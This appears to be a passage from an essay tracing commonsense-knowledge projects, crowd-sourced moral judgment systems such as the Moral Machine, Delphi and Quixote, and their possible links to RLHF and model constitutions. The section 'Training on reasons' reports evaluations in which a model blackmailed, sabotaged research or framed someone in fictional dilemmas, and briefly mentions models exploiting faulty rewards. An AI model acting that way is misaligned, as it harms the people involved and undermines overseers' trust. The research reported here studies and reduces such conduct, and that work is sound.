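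Cyc's inference engine uses an assertion as written, but a constitution affects a model through training, often on thousands of examples written by another model. Nobody can trace the model's answer back to a particular sentence in the constitution, as specialists can trace Cyc's conclusions to its assertions. Editing the constitution changes nothing until the developer retrains the model. Its writers can leave words such as "honest" undefined and rely on the model's existing sense of them, whereas Cyc's specialists had to state everything explicitly.

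A model may also fail to follow a principle it has learned. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released the April 2025 update. At Anthropic, models that recalled the constitution better tended to behave better, which suggests they had learned more than its wording. Yet their answers differed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think".

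### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it helps to teach a model why an action is right. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did one of these things in 22 percent of cases on average.

The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations. Although every example showed the right action, the rate fell only to 15 percent. They then instructed a model to think carefully about openness, rules and human authority when writing new responses to such dilemmas, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses also declined the temptation, but more of them explained the ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

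The examples of advice to users worked better still. They brought the rate down to about 1 percent with 3 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), while examples closely resembling the test needed about 85 million. The advice examples also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader assessment. Their result is more impressive because the model was trained on advising other people, while the test measured its own behaviour under temptation.

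In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In further tests, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the responses that explained more may also have been better in other ways. Anthropic was also testing its own methods on its own models, mostly smaller ones than its best. Still, the difference between 15 and 3 percent is hard to explain if only the actions matter, and it gives some support to Lenat's preference for general statements over large numbers of individual cases. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. They write that developers also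 need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution to prevent this.

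## From databases of facts to training on human values

RLHF could resemble the commonsense projects without having been influenced by them, because groups that collect answers from thousands of people can solve the same problems independently. Showing that the earlier projects influenced RLHF requires other evidence, such as citations, shared data or researchers who worked on both.

Between 2005 and 2021, several projects partly shifted from collecting facts to collecting judgments of right and wrong. If the commonsense projects led to RLHF, these are the most likely links.

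### Values already in the databases

The older databases already held many statements about what people want. Singh's figures imply that about 22,000 of Open Mind's early items were goals, likes or dislikes. ConceptNet also recorded what people don't want. Havasi and colleagues cite "People don't want to be hurt" as a statement that several contributors had supported.

These sentences describe people, but another entry in Open Mind, "Men should do the laundry", is about how they should behave. Judges in the project's 2002 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for neutrality. The rating made sense for a database of facts, because a program that looked up the entry would treat one side of an argument about housework as settled.

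Developers who use RLHF set out to collect such opinions, which counted against an entry in Open Mind. For example, an annotator who thinks men should do the laundry might compare two replies to a couple arguing about chores. The annotator may prefer the reply that takes that side, and the reward model will learn from the choice.

### Moral opinion from the Japanese web

A household robot needs to know what people find acceptable, and Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, proposed finding out from the Japanese web. They doubted that general rules would help in a kitchen, since a robot that must not harm anyone still has to know what harms whom. Their program searched for a thing or an action and counted the feelings that people expressed near it:

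```
positiveness = (liked + 1.3 × loved) / (disliked + 1.3 × hated)
```

For example, invented counts of 600 for "liked", 100 for "loved", 200 for "disliked" and 50 for "hated" give a score of 730/265, or about 2.8. The published formula puts the dislikes in the numerator, presumably by mistake, since that would give hated things the highest scores. Beer scored high on this measure and warm beer scored low.

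By 2014 the system could judge short phrases such as "to poison a dog". It counted the good and bad consequences that people described for such an act, including praise and punishment, and gave a score from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self* (Rzepka and Araki, 2014) reports that the system agreed with people in 77.8 percent of cases. Most of its failures came from missing context.

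The program used a human judgment only when more than two thirds of people agreed, and otherwise avoided the action. Mindpixel's question about whether murder is sometimes justifiable had a truth value of 0.6, so it would have fallen below this threshold. A standard reward model has no such threshold and scores a reply even when people disagree about it.

Rzepka and Araki assumed that most people judge other people's behaviour correctly, but they had doubts about their sample because anonymous bloggers, though they may be frank, do not represent a whole society. They planned to check the crowd's beliefs against scientific papers. This could correct factual mistakes, such as one about poisons, but could not settle moral questions, such as whether a kind lie is acceptable.

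### Stories that became rewards

Those bloggers never knew they were contributing. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of Georgia Tech instead used stories that people had written on request, and turned them into rewards for a program. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a Georgia Tech news release about their system, Quixote, gives the example of a robot sent to collect a prescription. Robbing the pharmacy might be quickest, but people in stories wait in line, so Quixote rewards the robot for waiting.

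In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested the system on a bank robbery in a simple virtual world. They used 60 stories in which Mechanical Turk workers had described, in short sentences, how John the robber and Sally the teller would behave. Software grouped sentences with similar meanings into events, worked out the possible orders of those events, and matched them with the 97 actions available in the virtual world. The system earned up to 2 points for an action that moved a story forward, depending on how well the action matched the event, and lost a point for any other action.

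Simple rewards written without the stories produced strange robberies. When the program was rewarded for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he opened the cash register himself and walked out without interacting with anyone. When the rewards drew on the stories, and a person matched events to actions by hand, the program acted out a robbery that fitted the contributors' accounts.

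When software did the matching, the result depended on how similar an action and an event had to be:

| Similarity required | Possible plots | Resulting robbery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | Fits the stories, but leaves out the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | Close to the version matched by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | Showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |

The last version still passed Harrison and Riedl's test, which required only that the sequence of events match a plot in the collection, although they thought most people would find the behaviour unnatural.

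Of all these projects, Quixote comes closest to linking commonsense collection with human feedback, because it turned a crowd's common sense directly into a reward. Its contributors described robberies in advance and never saw what the program did, whereas RLHF annotators judge the program's own outputs. The stories also showed the program how a robbery usually goes but did not teach it whether to commit one. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) adds that stories may lack the detail needed for tasks such as driving.

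*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) later used stories that do distinguish good behavior from bad. Its dataset comes from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other behaves well.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website run by researchers at MIT, asked people to choose between two outcomes, much as RLHF does. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and decided whom it should spare, for example three elderly pedestrians or the car's three passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people.

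Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Nearly half a million visitors also gave details such as their age, income and religion, and none of these reversed any of the preferences. Countries fell into three broad groups that differed considerably in the strength of some preferences.

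The visitors also tended to spare executives over homeless people, though this effect was weaker. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers should simply follow such results. They point out that German guidelines from 2017 forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues advise a government that takes this position to prepare for a backlash when a car kills a child.

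The website's original purpose was to find out how people think. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, realised that the same data could also make the decisions. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each, to model every voter's preferences, and then combined the models into one. The combined model gives each outcome a typical value and adds random noise that follows a bell curve:

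```
P(A preferred to B) = Φ(value of A − value of B)
```

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 84 percent, compared with 73 percent in the Bradley-Terry model that most reward models use. The two formulas differ only in the assumed shape of the noise.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that under either formula, all the common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest typical value as a winner. This doesn't contradict the earlier joke example, where the majority's favourite lost, because the theorem applies to the combined model. Combining the voters gives everybody the same typical values, which removes any split between them before the vote.

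They also warn against treating the numbers as measures of value. Another team had asked 289 Mechanical Turk workers which patients should receive donated kidneys, and used the answers to weight patients. If 90 percent of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times the old one's, but it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable.

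Language models now come close to matching these preferences without such a system. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models match the human choices more closely, although their developers probably did not train them specifically for these dilemmas.

### From ATOMIC to Delphi

One line of research did grow directly out of work on commonsense knowledge. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released ATOMIC, a collection of crowdworkers' answers about everyday events, including why someone did something and what the people involved would want next. Some of the same researchers then built Social Chemistry 101, for which crowdworkers read short descriptions of situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as "It is expected that you report crimes". These contributors were asked to judge how people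 should behave, whereas being such a judgment had counted against "Men should do the laundry".

In October 2021 the group released Delphi, a program that judges actions described in a few words. They trained it on 1.7 million judgments, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). Delphi calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

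Delphi's designers started from UNICORN, a language model already trained on commonsense questions, because moral judgments often depend on facts. For example, judging that nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, acknowledges funding from Machine Common Sense, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

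Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8 percent of new examples, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on judgments from the same collection, while GPT-4 had seen no examples of how those crowdworkers answered. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 percent when its prompt included such examples.

Part of the collection also showed more agreement than exists among the public. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), one of Delphi's sources, five Mechanical Turk workers judged each everyday example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. An example that divides people 60 to 40 would still pass 42 percent of the time by chance. In about a fifth of those cases, it would pass with the minority's answer, and the final dataset would not distinguish it from an example on which everyone agreed.

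### The argument over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that such a program is unsafe however accurate it becomes. They say that averaging people's opinions cannot produce an ethics, because people work out what is right by arguing and by dissenting from the majority. A program trained on the opinions of one moment leaves that process out. They add that no one can hold the program responsible for its verdicts.

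Their second objection is that Delphi's predictions become instructions. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what people believe, but a user who asks about an action and reads "It's wrong" receives a verdict on that action.

They also found that the answers mix different kinds of "should". Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a judgment about health. It gives the answer "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee, though the first case concerns a religious rule and the second a medical risk.

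Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from examples. First, general rules conflict in ordinary cases, such as a lie that protects somebody's feelings, and programs have trouble deciding which rule should take priority. Second, researchers who choose the rules impose their own values, and using a large collection of other people's judgments reduces the researchers' influence. For the second reason, they draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases.

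Jiang and colleagues admit most of the limits of their position. The crowdworkers were mainly educated white Americans, and Delphi picked up their biases and knew little about other cultures. Rawls himself later held that principles of justice should correct popular judgments, and Jiang and colleagues likewise want to combine examples with rules. They also say that releasing the judgments does not mean endorsing them.

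That disclaimer is a fair answer for a dataset but a weak one for a public website that issues verdicts. A program could avoid some of this problem by reporting how people's judgments differ, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) argues for preserving disagreement instead of reducing a community's view to one label. Reporting disagreement doesn't answer the second objection for RLHF, because the purpose of RLHF is to change what a system does.

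### McKinstry's plan for a neural network

McKinstry had proposed training a network on a crowd's judgments long before this work. He claimed Minsky told him in the 1990s that the idea could work, but that the collection "would have to be enormous". In 2000, Singh called the plan to train a neural network on Mindpixel's data "clearly ridiculous".

According to Kushner, McKinstry tried again in July 2002, emailing Singh a paper on language models. McKinstry said the paper described what he had been "babbling inarticulately about all these years" and that the models needed only "a corpus of validated propositions" to train on. Singh replied four days later that statistical methods were still too weak to learn complex things. Large datasets such as theirs helped, he wrote, "but we're still missing the right learning component".

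Singh was right about the methods of 2002, and his second answer was much more careful than his first. McKinstry was right that a network could learn common sense from language, but wrong about where most of that knowledge would come from. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the answers to Mindpixel's 1.5 million items would fit into less than 200 kilobytes. Even a billion answers would take about 125 megabytes. Storing the exact truth values would take a few times more, and the questions also contain information, but the total would still be far smaller than the trillions of words used to train a modern language model.

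Developers therefore reversed McKinstry's order, training the network on ordinary text first and on human judgments afterwards, when far fewer judgments are enough. A model that has already learned from text what a polite reply looks like needs comparatively few examples to learn that people want one.

### Web authors as volunteers

Vanderwende, a Microsoft researcher, suggested in *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) that the public had already written down much of what Open Mind was asking for. The paper treated people who wrote web pages as volunteers who had contributed common sense without meaning to. People may seldom state the obvious, but they reveal it when they mention an exception. From "A bat is the only mammal that can truly fly", a reader can infer that most mammals do not fly.

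Her program searched for phrases that reveal such assumptions. One page described a burn that "luckily didn't leave a scar", and the program inferred from "but luckily" that a nasty burn can leave one. Statements that follow "the Egyptians knew that" are also usually true, so the program inferred from another page that snake bites can cause serious illness.

In a first test, a single judge rated 300 of the program's statements. They averaged 4.83 out of 5 for truth and 2.4 for generality, while statements from Open Mind's volunteers averaged 4.28 and 3.26. The program had an advantage on truth because its material came from dictionary definitions, which the dictionaries' writers had already checked.

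Vanderwende had to write a pattern for each kind of clue, whereas a language model learns to use such clues during training. When its training text includes the sentence about the burn, the model has to predict the word after "didn't leave a". If it gives "scar" too low a probability, training raises that probability slightly. Over a vast amount of text, these adjustments teach the model what burns, snakes and bats usually do, without anyone listing the facts.

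Researchers later used the volunteers' sentences to test what language models had learned. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni and colleagues hid one word in each Open Mind sentence and had models fill the gap, as volunteers had once completed templates. The best model's first guess was right about a fifth of the time.

Vanderwende wanted to free volunteers to supply knowledge that ordinary writing does not reveal, such as causes and effects. Developers of language models later divided the work in a similar way, but they asked people to choose which behaviours a model should adopt from those it could already imitate. Text already contains plenty of evidence about what people value, as the Moral Machine results for language models suggest, but people still had to make this choice because text also contains rudeness, bad advice and lies.

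### Evidence of influence

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that introduced modern RLHF, cites none of the four commonsense projects. It builds on earlier research on programs that learn from human ratings and rankings, and credits its basic approach to work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The commonsense projects could still have influenced the paper, since researchers rarely cite everything that shaped their thinking, but the work it does cite is enough to explain its origins.

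*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces reinforcement learning to the psychology of reward and the engineering of control systems. It traces the measurement of preferences to Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasure and pain and to later economic theories of utility. Lenat's project to write down common sense in logic belongs to neither tradition.

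Shared sources can explain some of the similarities. The Moral Machine voting system and RLHF both fit a hidden value to pairwise choices, a method statisticians and psychologists had worked out by the 1950s. Rzepka and Araki also drew on Bentham. The dates rule out some possible influences on RLHF as well. Noothigattu and colleagues published in the same year as Christiano and colleagues, and Delphi came four years later. By 2019 the influence ran the other way, since *Learning Norms from Stories* cites both Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper and OpenAI's first work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences.

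In 2003 the Knowledge Capture conference included a paper on building knowledge bases by mass collaboration, which Vanderwende cites. In 2009 Knox and Stone used the same conference series to present TAMER, a system in which a person rewards a program while it learns. The shared venue suggests a connection but does not show that one paper influenced the other. Christiano and colleagues mention Knox and Stone's work but say its method is less like their own.

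The best evidence that commonsense projects influenced the collection of human feedback concerns the use of crowds. In 2008, Snow and colleagues showed that a few non-experts on Mechanical Turk could match an expert, and they listed Open Mind and the word game Verbosity among earlier efforts to collect labels from the public. Their paper helped make paid crowdwork normal in language research. Anthropic later recruited some of the crowdworkers for its 2022 assistant through Mechanical Turk, and Talat and colleagues note that all of Delphi's source datasets relied on Mechanical Turk for their judgments.

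This route passed on the method of asking ordinary people small questions and collecting several answers to make up for one person's mistakes, but not the idea of training a program on a reward. Snow and colleagues named Open Mind as one of several examples, and Amazon had opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 for unrelated reasons. Developers would probably have turned to crowds for their comparisons even without Open Mind.
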